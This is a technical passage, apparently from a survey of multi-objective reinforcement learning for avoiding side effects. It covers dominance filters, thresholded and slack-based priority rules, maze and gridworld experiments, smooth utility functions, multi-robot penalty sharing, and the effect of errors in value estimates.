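The filter can remove an action that the rule ranks highest, but if the menu is finite and the rule is weakly monotone, it always leaves another action ranked equally high. If the filter removes a top-ranked action **v**, then some non-dominated action **u** dominates **v**, because a chain of dominance can't loop and so must end on a finite menu. A weakly monotone rule ranks **u** at least as high as **v**, and nothing ranks above **v**, so **u** is also top-ranked.

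The menu has to be finite, because otherwise the filter could remove every route. Suppose infinitely many routes all have a task score of 10, with safety scores of −1, −1/2, −1/3 and so on. Each route dominates the one before it, so the filter would remove them all, although every route is optimal for an agent with a safety threshold of −4.

The slack rule needs a separate argument because its cut-offs depend on which actions are available. At any stage, the action with the best score is either non-dominated or dominated by some non-dominated action. In the second case, the dominating action passes the same earlier cut-offs and scores at least as well at the current stage. Filtering out dominated actions therefore does not change the best score or the cut-off at any stage, and at least one of the actions that the slack rule allowed remains available.

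The guarantee doesn't cover Chebyshev distance with a low reference point, because that rule isn't monotone. In this case, the filter rejects d, the rule's first choice. That improves the decision if the designer misplaced the reference point, but it is a mistake if the designer wanted a score of exactly 7.

Another way to break the ties is to compare the original scores once the thresholds have done their work:

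```
choose_with_final_comparison(menu, rule):
    tied = all actions that rule allows from menu
    for each objective i, in order of priority:
        best = highest unclipped score on i in tied
        remove every action scoring below best from tied
    return any action in tied
```

With safety first and a threshold of −4, the rule allows a and b, and comparing their unclipped safety scores removes b. With the task first and a slack of 3, the rule allows a and d, and comparing their task scores removes d.

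The rules that use cut-offs always choose a non-dominated action. If an action **u** dominated the chosen action, the rule would also have allowed **u**, by the earlier proof. The final comparison is a strict priority order, so it would have ranked **u** higher.

Under a thresholded ordering with two objectives, the filter and the final comparison select the same value vector. Tied actions have equal scores on the last objective, so one dominates the other unless all their scores are identical. With three objectives, the two methods can differ. Suppose one route breaks a cup and scores (10, −3, 0), another scratches a table and scores (10, 0, −3), and each kind of harm has a threshold of −4. The filter keeps both routes, and the final comparison picks the one that does less of the higher-priority harm.

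### A maze where the goal comes first

In a task with many steps, a rule that allows a small loss at each step can keep the agent from ever finishing. Tercan and Prabhu show this with a small maze, in which S is the start, G is the goal and H is a hazard.

```
row 2    .    G    .
row 1    H    H    .
row 0    .    S    .
```

The agent moves up, down, left or right, and a move off the grid leaves it where it is. The top-priority objective is to reach the goal, which earns a reward of R = 1 with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The second is to avoid hazards, each of which gives a reward of −5, left undiscounted for simplicity. Going straight up takes two steps and scores (0.9, −5), with the goal listed first. The detour to the right takes four steps and scores (0.729, 0). Neither route dominates the other, and a designer might well want the detour.

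In the top-right corner, an agent that moves left reaches the goal at once and gets (1, 0). Moving right bumps into the wall, and if the agent then moves left it gets (0.9, 0), so moving right is dominated.

No single threshold makes the agent take the detour and reliably reach the goal. To allow the detour at the start, the threshold on the goal has to be at most 0.729. But then both moves in the corner are acceptable, and they tie on hazards. An agent that breaks this tie in favour of moving right will bump into the wall forever. It treats each bump as a delay of only one step, because the stored value is based on moving left next time. To exclude the bump, the threshold would have to be above 0.9, but then the agent would ignore the hazards at the start and walk over one.

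A fixed slack fails in a similar way. Allowing the detour at the start requires a slack of at least 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171, and excluding the bump in the corner requires a slack below 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. In general, both conditions can hold only if R(1 − γ) > Rγ(1 − γ²), so γ must be below about 0.62, but designers usually set it close to 1.

The earlier proof still holds here, because each bump is a tie on hazards. But the losses accumulate, and the agent ends up with (0, 0) when it could have had (0.729, 0). *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that thresholded Q-learning is suitable only for problems where small local imperfections in the policy are acceptable, and in this maze one such imperfection keeps the agent from reaching its goal.

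### Needless sacrifices and cyclic action selection

Tercan and Prabhu diagnose the bump as an unnecessary sacrifice, because the agent gives up value on the goal although avoiding hazards doesn't require it. Their remedy, cyclic action selection, returns to the goal at the end:

```
cyclic_choice(actions):
    A1 = actions acceptable on the goal
    if A1 has at most one action:
        return the action in actions that is best on the goal
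    A2 = actions in A1 acceptable on hazards
    if A2 has at most one action:
        return the action in A1 that is best on hazards
    return the action in A2 that is best on the goal
```

In the corner, moving left and moving right are acceptable on both objectives, and the last line picks left. This is close to the final comparison of unclipped values, but it also applies a threshold or slack to hazards.

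Tercan and Prabhu call the attempt "half-failed". Avoiding hazards was supposed to be open-ended, and giving it a threshold takes away some of the intuitiveness that was one of the method's main attractions. The two thresholds also interact in complicated ways when the agent decides which detours to take, and success in their experiments was highly sensitive to both.

The method also doesn't solve a second problem, which they show with a taller maze. This maze has four rows of hazards, two with a penalty of 5 per tile and two with a penalty of 4. Going around any row takes two extra steps. A natural policy would avoid the worse hazards and cross the milder ones. But because of discounting, a two-step detour reduces the task return more near the goal than far from it. With γ at 0.9, the loss is 0.171 for going around the last row and 0.139 for going around the row before it. The last row has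 the worse hazards, but any slack that allows a detour around it also allows a detour around the milder row before it.

A further difficulty arises at the start of the small maze. The learner stores the best goal value for each move and, separately, the best hazard value among acceptable continuations. Moving down at the start only bumps into the wall. Its stored goal value is 0.81, which requires the agent to cross the hazard afterward, and its stored hazard value is 0, which requires the agent to take the detour. No route earns (0.81, 0), yet that vector appears to dominate the detour's (0.729, 0). If the thresholds allow the detour, cyclic selection picks the bump, and a dominance filter using the same values would reject the detour.

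As in the hall with two doors, the solution is to store sets of attainable vectors and then follow the chosen plan. After bumping into the wall once, the agent can get (0.81, −5) or (0.656, 0). Going straight up gives (0.9, −5), which dominates the first, and the detour gives (0.729, 0), which dominates the second. The filter therefore rejects the bump and keeps both the straight route and the detour.

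Tercan also tried correcting the stored goal values by assuming that the agent's next action would be the one its full decision rule selects, but this version could oscillate. When the agent plans to move left in the corner, moving right looks acceptable. Once the agent counts moving right as an option for the next step too, the value of moving right shrinks at every update until it falls below the threshold. Then the agent plans to move left again, and the cycle repeats.

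Tercan and Prabhu eventually turned to a method that adjusts the whole policy at once. It improves the most important objective still below its threshold, and changes the policy only in directions that shouldn't worsen more important objectives. In a maze with the same two priorities, 4 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. The method can therefore find policies that thresholded Q-learning misses, but it doesn't do so reliably.

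### A tiny gain for a large harm

Suppose the courier robot finds another route, e, that scores (10.01, −4). It is slightly faster than a but breaks the vase. If the robot puts safety first with a threshold of −4, both routes count as safe, and it chooses e for its higher task score. A dominance filter doesn't remove e, because a and e are incomparable. The final comparison doesn't change the choice either, because there is no tie to break. Over 1,000 deliveries, choosing e instead of a gains 10 units of task value and does 4,000 units of harm.

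This is a more serious weakness than the tie between a and b. Real side effects may well change the task score slightly, and even the smallest change in the harmful action's favour lets it pass the filter. To reject e, the designer has to make some judgement about how much harm a gain is worth. A weighted sum rejects it if a unit of safety is worth more than 0.0025 units of task value. A stricter threshold also rejects it, but may rule out harm that the task requires.

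Another option is cyclic selection, now with safety as the first objective. The robot first keeps the routes with a safety score of at least −4, then keeps those within 0.5 of the best remaining task score, and then takes the safest. On the menu {a, b, d, e}, the second step removes d and the third picks a. The robot no longer breaks a vase to gain 0.01, though it would still break one to gain 0.6. If there were also a harmless route with a task score of 9.8, it would tie with a on safety, and the robot could choose it, needlessly sacrificing task score. The filter is therefore still useful.

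### The axioms behind strict priority

An agent that puts safety strictly first never takes e. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) starts from axioms about preferences to respond to the usual objection that such an agent can't be maximising any sensible measure of value.

The classical result is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and it uses four axioms:

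- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into p and q, with the same probability, doesn't change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if q ranks between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single number. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without the continuity axiom, the agent still ranks lotteries by expected utility, but the utilities are vectors, and it compares their components in strict priority order.

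Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First, which assumes an outcome so bad that any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. This contradicts continuity. Suppose p and q are lotteries with no chance of this disaster, and p is better than q. Continuity requires some mixture of p and the disaster to be exactly as good as q, but p alone is better than q, and adding any chance of the disaster makes it worse than q.

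If the agent keeps the other three axioms and continuity among safe outcomes, two numbers per outcome are enough to represent its preferences. A safe outcome o has utility (0, u(o)), and the disaster has utility (−1, 0). The first entry of a lottery's expected utility is then minus the probability of disaster. The agent minimises that probability and uses the second entry only to break ties.

To extend this to sequences of events, Shakerinava and colleagues assume that past events don't change how the agent ranks what may follow, except that after some events nothing further matters. A safe event with reward r, followed by a future with utility (u₁, u₂), then has utility

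(u₁, (1 + u₁)r + γu₂)

where γ may depend on the event. Since 1 + u₁ is the probability that the future stays safe, a reward of 10 now counts as only 9 if there is a 10% chance of disaster later.

Shakerinava and colleagues point out that constrained problems, such as those with a harm limit, violate independence as well as continuity. For example, suppose the limit on average harm is 4 and the agent must choose between (12, −6) and (10, 0). It takes (10, 0), because the other option breaks the limit. Now let a coin toss decide whether the agent gets its choice or (0, 0). The averages become (6, −3) and (5, 0). Both are within the limit, so the agent now prefers the more harmful option, although the same coin toss was added to both.

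Strict priority also makes planning simpler. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that some policy without randomness or memory is optimal from every starting state at once, whereas a constrained agent may have to randomise, and its best policy may depend on where it starts. (The proof assumes that every entry of the utility is discounted, which the probability of disaster in the safety-first model isn't.)

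The drawback of a strict order is that any difference in risk, however small, outweighs everything else. An agent would abandon a delivery to lower the chance of disaster from 1.1 in a billion to 1 in a billion. And because two risks are seldom exactly equal, the task score might hardly ever affect the agent's choices. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a strict order is appropriate only when the objectives can't be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. The Safety First axiom reasonably describes many people's feelings about a catastrophe. But nobody thinks a scuffed floor is infinitely bad, so the axiom doesn't justify putting the avoidance of scuffs ahead of every delivery.

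## Gridworld experiments on side effects

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues tested thresholded rules on simulated side effects in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*. Their agents moved around gridworlds, small maps of square tiles that are simple enough for us to work out by hand which routes dominate others.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues trained agents on a task reward and an impact reward, a safety objective that measures changes to the surroundings. They then graded each agent's behaviour with a third score, which the agent did not receive. This score represents what the designer wants, including things the task reward leaves out. The grading method comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments for unsafe behaviour that includes a side-effects world based on the box-pushing game Sokoban. For comparison,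 the researchers also trained an ordinary agent with a single objective.

### Four worlds and a hidden score

| World | Task | Possible side effect | Hidden penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | carry two bottles to the far end of a corridor | dropping a bottle, which breaks | 50 per bottle on the floor at the end |
| Unbreakable Bottles | the same | dropping a bottle and leaving it there | 50 per bottle on the floor at the end |
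| Sokoban | get past a box to reach a goal | pushing the box into a corner, where it gets stuck | 25 per wall that the box touches at the end |
| Doors | reach a goal | leaving doors open | 10 per open door at the end |

The agent loses one task point for every move. It earns 25 points for each bottle it delivers and 50 for reaching the goal in the other two worlds. The hidden score is the task score minus the penalty in the last column.

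The impact reward depends on how far the surroundings have changed from the starting state. Let D(s) be the amount of change in state s. In Doors, D is 0 when all the doors are closed and 1 when at least one is open. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives

impact reward = D(s) − D(s′).

Opening the first door therefore earns −1, and closing the last open one earns +1. With γ set to 1, as in these worlds, the intermediate terms cancel when we add up an episode:

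total impact = D(start) − D(end) = −D(end).

An agent can't gain reward by repeatedly opening and closing a door, because the rewards from each round trip sum to zero. Limiting harm over a whole episode normally requires the agent to remember how much harm it has done, but here the current state already contains that information. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues list this simpler state space as an advantage, along with not having to write a new impact reward for each task.

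### Doors

In Doors, the agent can reach the goal in 10 moves by going around the doors, in 6 by going through and leaving them open, or in 8 by going through and closing them on the way.

| Route | Moves | Task | Impact | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| detour | 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| doors left open | 6 | 44 | −1 | 24 |
| doors closed behind | 8 | 42 | 0 | 42 |

Closing the doors dominates the detour, because both leave the world as it was and closing the doors takes two fewer moves. Leaving the doors open is incomparable with both other routes. The dominance test therefore rejects only the detour, and the agent must still choose between closing the doors and leaving them open to gain two task points.

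(Agents in later experiments had hidden scores of 43 when they closed the doors and 25 when they left both open, one point more than in the table. Either the last move is free or the stated counts for these routes are one too high. The order of the routes is the same in both cases.)

The result changes if the agent receives a one-point impact penalty for each step with an open door. The agent can't walk through a door without opening it, so closing the doors behind it now scores (42, −n), where n is at least 1. The detour still scores (40, 0), so neither option dominates the other, and an agent that puts safety strictly first will take the detour.

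Which measure is better depends on why open doors are bad. If they let out heat or a cat, the time they stay open matters, and the detour may be the right choice. If the designer only wants the building left as it was, the measure based on the final state is right. Counting the steps a door is open would also give the agent little reason to close it at the last moment. If the agent is one move from the goal and a door is still open, closing it reduces impact by at most one point and loses one task point, although the hidden score would improve by 9.

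### One bottle or two

The Bottles worlds have a corridor of five tiles, with a supply of bottles at one end and the destination at the other. The agent can carry one or two bottles. If it carries two, then on each of the three tiles in between it has a 10% chance of dropping one.

Carrying one bottle at a time takes 14 moves, counting the pick-ups, and nothing can fall, so it scores (36, 0) in both worlds. Carrying two takes 6 moves if nothing falls. In Unbreakable Bottles, the agent drops 0.3 bottles on average and can pick up each one for one extra move, so carrying two scores (43.7, 0) and dominates carrying one at a time.

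In Breakable Bottles, an agent that drops a bottle has to fetch a replacement. Suppose it delivers the bottle it still has and then goes back for one more. Carrying two bottles then has a 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, chance of a breakage and an average score of about (41.6, −0.27). Carrying one at a time scores (36, 0). Neither score dominates the other, so Pareto dominance can't decide between the plans. The hidden score averages 28 for carrying two and 36 for carrying one, so the designer prefers carrying one, but only because of the size of the hidden penalty.

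Cautious behaviour is therefore sensible in the world where bottles can break but wasteful in the one where they can't. An agent has to learn which world it is in, so it needs fairly accurate values before it can use the dominance test.

A maintained public version of these worlds, Farama Foundation's *Breakable-Bottles*, splits the task into two objectives, time and deliveries. This doesn't change the comparison above, because every finished episode delivers two bottles. The Farama version also corrects the published number of states from 240 to 360, because the original count left out the final state in which both bottles have been delivered.

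### Thresholds, noise and paralysis

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues compared several priority-based rules. One sets a threshold only on impact and maximises the task score among the actions that meet it. Another sets thresholds on both objectives and then compares the unclipped values, which stops a dominated action from winning a tie.

Thresholded agents could learn to balance the task against its side effects, but the experiments revealed two problems. The first is that thresholding is sensitive to noise in the estimated values. Suppose two actions are harmless, with a true impact of 0, and the impact threshold is −0.1. The useful action has a task value of 42 and an estimated impact of −0.12, while the pointless one has a task value of −30 and an estimated impact of −0.05. Only the pointless action meets the threshold, so the agent takes it and loses 72 task points, even though the useful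 action dominates it on the true values, (42, 0) against (−30, 0). *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) uses thresholded ordering for its own tests of noise partly because of this sensitivity.

The second problem is paralysis, in which an agent stops doing anything useful because every way of finishing the task looks too risky. A learning agent sometimes takes random actions, and some of them break bottles. The agent includes these accidents when it estimates the impact of heading for the destination. If they push every action that would finish the task below the threshold, but pacing about at the start stays above it, the agent will do that instead. The problem fades as the agent explores less and its estimates of the risk fall.

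A dominance filter wouldn't have prevented this. If the agent estimates (30, −0.2) for finishing and (−50, 0) for pacing about, the two are incomparable, and the filter keeps both. Once the agent correctly estimates that finishing carefully is harmless, pacing about is dominated, but by then the threshold rule also rejects it because of its task score.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* warns of a related problem with measures that compare the world to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Because completing the task changes the world, such a measure may lead the agent to avoid the task, or to finish it and then undo the result. The impact rewards in the four gridworlds avoid this problem by counting only bottles, boxes and doors, so reaching the goal has no impact.

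### Smooth rules that weigh losses more heavily

A smooth utility function might avoid both the ties and the paralysis, because it always gives some weight to each objective. Other researchers tested this idea in the same four worlds. Their most successful function, SFELLA (split-function exponential-log loss aversion), transforms each value as follows and adds the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0

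f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise.

Under this function, a gain of 1 adds 0.69 and a loss of 1 subtracts 1.72. Each further gain counts for less than the one before, and each further loss for more. The function has no threshold and treats all objectives alike, so whichever one becomes strongly negative gets priority.

SFELLA is strictly monotone because its slope is positive everywhere. By the earlier proof, it ranks a dominating vector above the one it dominates, so when values are exact, it can't produce the ties that thresholds do. For the courier robot, walking around the furniture (a) scores ln 11, or 2.40. Creeping (d) scores 2.08, cutting the corner (c) 0.85, and breaking the vase (b) −51.2. SFELLA also rejects the route that breaks a vase to gain 0.01 task points, which a dominance filter would keep.

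However, it rejects that route only because it uses a fixed trade-off between harm and task value, and that trade-off depends on the units. If the designer divides all the safety scores by 100, the penalty for c's harm is only 0.01, and the robot cuts the corner. The robot still prefers a to b, because changing the units can't reverse a dominance relation.

Strict monotonicity may also be too weak to help in practice. A related function, ELA, uses 1 − e⁻ˣ for both gains and losses. Its task scores for the detour in Doors and the quicker route with closed doors differ by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which standard computer arithmetic treats as a tie. ELA had the lowest average hidden score of the five reported rules while learning Doors, perhaps partly because the function is so flat at these values.

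The flatness of ELA also showed in a world where agents gathered food, drink and gold. When the reward for gold was 16 times its starting value, an agent using SFELLA spent about 258 of its last 5,000 steps collecting gold. An agent using MORE, which is the same as ELA apart from a constant, spent 40. The MORE agent visited the gold less often once the reward passed a certain point.

Another function, SEBA, leaves the task value unchanged and negates the square of the impact value. This is monotone only when impact rewards are zero or negative, and the researchers found that some in these worlds were positive. For example, an agent standing beside an open door can earn +1 by closing it, but SEBA turns this into −1, as if closing the door were harmful. If two routes from there had equal task scores, SEBA would rank the one that left the door open higher, even though it is dominated.

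### Where the smooth rule won and lost

The researchers trained each agent for 5,000 episodes, tested it for another 100, and repeated every condition 100 times. The table gives average hidden scores for SFELLA and for the rule with a threshold on impact only.

| World | Threshold, while learning | SFELLA, while learning | Threshold, afterwards | SFELLA, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 1.8 | 6.5 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
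| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.1 | 28.0 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Doors | 3.9 | 4.4 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Sokoban | 10.8 | −10.3 | 40.0 | 4.4 |

In the first three worlds, both rules performed equally well by the end of training, but SFELLA made fewer serious mistakes while learning. The gap was largest in Breakable Bottles. In some repetitions there, the threshold rule's task score stopped improving around episode 2,000 and caught up only around episode 4,000, which fits the account of paralysis. Making fewer mistakes during training matters much more if the agent has to learn in a real building than if it can learn in a simulator.

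SFELLA did badly in Sokoban. The final scores suggest that the fast route earns 46 task points but jams the box against two walls, for a hidden score of −4. They also suggest that a slower route earns 40 and presumably puts the box back. SFELLA averaged 4.4, which means it usually took the fast route. But with the stated rewards, it should prefer the slow route, which scores ln 41, or 3.71, compared with ln 47 + 1 − e, or 2.13, for the fast one. The cause is therefore probably how the agents learned or the size of the impact reward they actually received. When the researchers multiplied the impact reward by 10, SFELLA reached 40. They suggest that getting the impact right before pursuing the task may be especially important in Sokoban.

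They also repeated the experiment with the task reward multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100, and then did the same with the impact reward. Scaling the task reward hardly changed the threshold rule's final scores, as we would expect, because the rule never weighs task points against impact. In Sokoban, the rule scored 40 at all four task scales, while SFELLA scored 3.0 at the two largest.

Shrinking the impact reward hurt the threshold rule more, because a fixed threshold then allows more harm. With the impact reward at a tenth of its normal size, the threshold rule left the doors open and scored 25 in Doors, while SFELLA still closed them and scored 43. In Breakable Bottles at the same scale, both rules failed, and SFELLA's final score of 16.0 was the worse of the two. The researchers had predicted that SFELLA would cope better with a change of scale, but concluded that the evidence was mixed.

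In a further test, the researchers deliberately reintroduced ties by rounding one of the two values before applying SFELLA, which makes the function flat between steps. In Breakable Bottles, rounding impact to the nearest whole number lowered the average score during learning from 6.6 to 4.1. Rounding it to the nearest 100 reduced all measured harm to zero, and the score fell to 1.4, slightly below the threshold rule's. Rounding the task value to the nearest 100 lowered the score much further, to −40.4, presumably because it removed the agent's incentive to finish. In Unbreakable Bottles, however, rounding impact slightly improved the score, perhaps because a briefly dropped bottle does no lasting harm there.

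None of these tests counted how often an agent chose a dominated action, and that count can't be inferred from the hidden score. With the impact reward 100 times larger, the final score in Unbreakable Bottles fell to 37.8 for the threshold rule and 39.4 for SFELLA, when 43.7 was available. Many of the agents may have switched to carrying one bottle at a time, which is dominated and scores 36, but agents that wandered or occasionally left a bottle on the floor could have produced the same averages. Distinguishing these explanations would require computing the exact value vectors and comparing every choice with its alternatives. That is feasible in a world with 360 states, which is probably the best reason to study the question in worlds this small. Scores from these worlds are much weaker evidence of how often agents would choose dominated actions when real side effects are involved.

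### Task first, within a slack

The threshold rule above protects the surroundings first. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) put the agent's task first instead. Their agent reduces side effects as far as it can within a slack, which is the loss in task performance it is allowed. This suits harm that is unwelcome but tolerable. In their example, a robot that pushes a box across a rug leaves dirt on it, and a user may prefer some dirt to a delivery that takes ten times as long.

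The designer left the rug out of the robot's model, so the robot's first plan doesn't account for it. The robot then collects feedback, trains a program to predict the penalty for each action in each state, and plans again with that penalty as a second objective. Learning about side effects leaves the original task reward unchanged.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, also calculate the smallest slack that allows the agent to avoid side effects altogether:

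1. Find the best task value when every action is available.
2. Disable all the actions that cause side effects.
3. Find the best task value again.
4. Return the difference, or infinity if the agent can no longer complete the task.

If the best plan takes 20 steps and the best plan that avoids the rug takes 23, the slack must be at least 3 to permit the detour. Wray and colleagues' rule for dividing a total slack of 3 among decisions allows a loss of only 0.15 at each decision when γ is 0.95. Taken literally, the rule would forbid a detour whose entire loss occurs at a single decision.

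The method breaks ties in favour of the task, which matters in one of its test worlds. A car loses 2 points of task score for crossing a tile slowly and 1 for crossing it fast. Driving fast through a puddle splashes water, which carries a safety penalty of 10 if pedestrians are nearby and 5 otherwise. At a puddle, driving slowly scores (−2, 0) for task and safety, and driving fast scores (−1, −5) or (−1, −10), so neither dominates. On a dry tile, driving fast scores (−1, 0) and dominates driving slowly, which scores (−2, 0). A slack rule without a tie-break could let the car drive slowly along a dry road, because the delay is within the slack and both speeds are harmless. The tie-break prevents this, just as the final comparison of task scores stopped the courier robot from creeping.

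The tie-break doesn't stop the agent from making a large sacrifice for a small benefit. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a case in which giving up 25% of the task value leaves an expected penalty of 3, and giving up 50% removes it. The agent will give up 50% if the slack allows it. The courier that broke a vase to save a moment made the opposite trade, giving up safety for a small gain on the task. Pareto dominance can't rule out the choice in either case, because each option is better on one objective.

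The experiments tested the car and a box-pushing robot on grids of 15 by 15 tiles, with five maps for each and 100 trials. As the slack rose from 40% to 100% of the calculated minimum, the penalty for side effects tended to fall, while the task cost changed only slightly. When some harm was unavoidable, the experiments used a slack of 15% of the expected task cost, because the calculated slacks had usually been within that range.

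The results depended heavily on the type of feedback. When a person watched the agent and stopped it at each bad action, the agent needed few samples, but this method requires constant supervision. Demonstrations worked less reliably because they gave no information about places the person never visited. When the person disapproved only of severe side effects, the agent did not learn about the mild ones. The agent must also be able to perceive what makes an action harmful. When the researchers removed the floor surface from the robot's state description, the robot could no longer distinguish pushing a box over a rug from pushing it over bare floor. A dominance test would fail here too, because both actions would have the same estimated harm.

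When rug covers the whole floor, Saisubramanian and colleagues propose that a person change the environment, for instance by rolling up the rug. This changes the available options rather than improving the choice among them. Once the rug is gone, the direct route is harmless and dominates any longer one, so the robot no longer faces a trade-off. These studies report average penalties and task costs but, like the earlier gridworld experiments, not the number of dominated choices.

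### Several robots

Some side effects appear only when several robots act at once. One warehouse robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor causes no problem, but several may block human workers. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, address this with a learning method that uses slack and coordinates choices within small groups of agents. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, object that such coordination becomes intractable in large systems. Their method uses a central program to divide the joint penalty among the robots, so each can plan alone, prioritizing its task over reducing its share of the penalty.

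A robot's share depends on how much it could have reduced the penalty by changing something under its control, such as the size of its shelf. Let R be the joint penalty, R_max the largest possible one, and Rᵢ the lowest that robot i could have achieved while the others stayed as they were. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the program computes

bᵢ = ½(R_max + R − Rᵢ)

and divides R in proportion to these numbers. Suppose R and R_max are both 10, the first robot could have lowered the penalty to 2, and the second could have done nothing about it. Then b₁ is 9 and b₂ is 5, so the first robot is charged about 6.4 and the second 3.6. The second robot still pays, although less than an equal share.

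The shares come from the robots' original plans, so they don't measure harm under new ones. If both robots move to the same second corridor, they may block that one instead. A robot can therefore find an alternative that dominates its old plan on its own task score and penalty, while the group is no better off. Rustagi and Saisubramanian reduce this problem by training a program to predict penalties in situations that haven't occurred yet.

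In simulations with up to 100 robots, their method reduced the joint penalty more than the alternatives they tested, even when only half of the robots changed their plans. They also tested it on two real robots in a space where some side effects were unavoidable. The robots entered harmful states 40.3% of the time with their original plans and 10.3% of the time with the new ones. An alternative that used a weighted sum of each robot's task reward and its consideration for others did worse than the original plans, with robots entering harmful states 46.8% of the time.

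## Experiments with mistaken value estimates

A dominance test compares value vectors, but a learning agent only has estimates of them. The test may discard a good action if the agent overestimates an alternative, or keep a dominated action if the agent overestimates that action. In the gridworlds, a small error was enough to move a useful action past a threshold.

The errors have several sources. Early in training, an estimate is based on a few lucky or unlucky results. The agent's policy also keeps changing, so older results come from behaviour it no longer follows. A neural network uses the same parameters to estimate values in many states (function approximation), so correcting one estimate changes others.

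Q-learning also tends to overestimate, because it updates each value using the next action that looks best. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is −1 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. On a safety objective, such an error makes an action look less harmful than it is.

### Overestimates in Deep Sea Treasure

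Vamplew and colleagues, who identified value function interference, also measured how overestimation affects an agent's choices. They used a version of *Deep Sea Treasure* with ten non-dominated policies and treated each policy as a single option with a treasure score and a time score. The agent received the true scores with some error added, rather than learning them, and chose an option using a weighted sum, Chebyshev distance or a threshold on time.

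For each rule and each size of error, the agent made 1,000 choices, with new random weights or a new random threshold each time. In one set of trials, the researchers added the same amount, up to 5, to both scores of every option. In the other, they added a separate random error to each score, between zero and a maximum of up to 5.

Equal errors did not change the choices made by weighted sums, because they raised every option's total by the same amount. The threshold rule made many mistakes even when the error was very small, and almost all of its choices were wrong when the error was large. Chebyshev distance made some mistakes, but fewer than the threshold rule. The threshold rule's mistakes also caused larger losses than those of Chebyshev distance, measured as a share of the loss from the worst possible choice.

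One option had true scores of 18.5 for treasure and −14 for time. It ranked eighth because it was too slow to meet the time threshold of −13. When the researchers added 2.5 to every score, its time score rose to −11.5, which met the threshold, and its treasure score then ranked it first.

Unequal errors led to more mistakes under all three rules. Weighted sums now failed too, though they remained much more reliable than thresholds. Chebyshev distance led to the wrong option more often than weighted sums did, but when the errors were large, its mistakes were slightly less serious.

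### When errors affect dominance

Suppose the agent adds the same error vector **e** to every action's true value. The difference between two estimates is then

(**u** + **e**) − (**v** + **e**) = **u** − **v**,

so every dominance relation stays as it was. This is true even if the error on the task differs from the error on safety. A threshold stays where it is while the scores move, so overestimating every time score by 2.5 has the same effect as lowering the threshold from −13 to −15.5. Under Chebyshev distance, an equal error shrinks each weighted gap in proportion to its weight, which can change which gap is largest.

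If the errors differ between actions, **u** still appears to dominate **v** only when

uᵢ − vᵢ ≥ (error in vᵢ) − (error in uᵢ)

on every objective, with at least one strict inequality. A dominated action can therefore escape rejection through an error on a single objective. When the shortcut c is closed, the courier's vase-breaking route b is very easy to hide in this way. It ties with a on the task, so if the two task errors are independent and equally spread, b will look faster about half the time, and the test will keep it. The difference of 4 in safety doesn't help.

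A good action can also fail the test. The careful route a (10, 0) is safer than the shortcut c (12, −1) by only 1. If the agent overestimates c's safety by more than 1, c appears to dominate a. This kind of mistake is more likely when there are many alternatives, because a large enough overestimate of any one of them can cause a good action to be rejected.

None of the ten options in the treasure experiment was dominated, so every mistake was a wrong trade-off, and the results don't show how often errors make a dominance test fail. Adding an eleventh option at (18, −16) gives some idea. The option at (18.5, −14) dominates it, because it is better by 0.5 on treasure and by 2 on time. Errors of any size leave this dominance intact if they are equal for both options, but unequal errors can hide it once their maximum exceeds 0.5.

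If two errors are independent and uniform between 0 and M, the first exceeds the second by more than g with probability ½(1 − g/M)², for 0 ≤ g < M.

| Largest error M | Looks better on treasure | Looks better on time | Dominance hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| 2 | 28% | 0% | 28% |
| 5 | 41% | 18% | 51% |

At M = 5, there is also a 7% chance that the worse option looks better on both scores. The test would then reject the good option and keep the bad one. (These figures are for this pair alone. Some other option might also appear to dominate either of them.)

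### Space Traders

Vamplew and colleagues introduced the Space Traders problem in 2020 to show how value-based learners fail when moves have random results. An agent flies from planet A to planet B with a shipment and returns with the payment. It can take an indirect route (I), which is slow but always succeeds, or a direct route (D), which fails 10% of the time. It can also use a teleporter (T), which takes no time but fails 15% of the time. A failure ends the mission. The task score is 1 for a completed mission, and the second score is the negative of the time taken.

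There are nine fixed policies, each with one route out and one route back. Their average scores are as follows.

| Policy (out, back) | Success | Time | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 1 | −22 | none |
| ID | 0.9 | −19.9 | DI |
| IT | 0.85 | −12 | TI |
| DI | 0.9 | −14.5 | none |
| DD | 0.81 | −12.61 | TI |
| DT | 0.765 | −5.5 | none |
| TI | 0.85 | −8.5 | none |
| TD | 0.765 | −6.715 | DT |
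| TT | 0.7225 | 0 | none |

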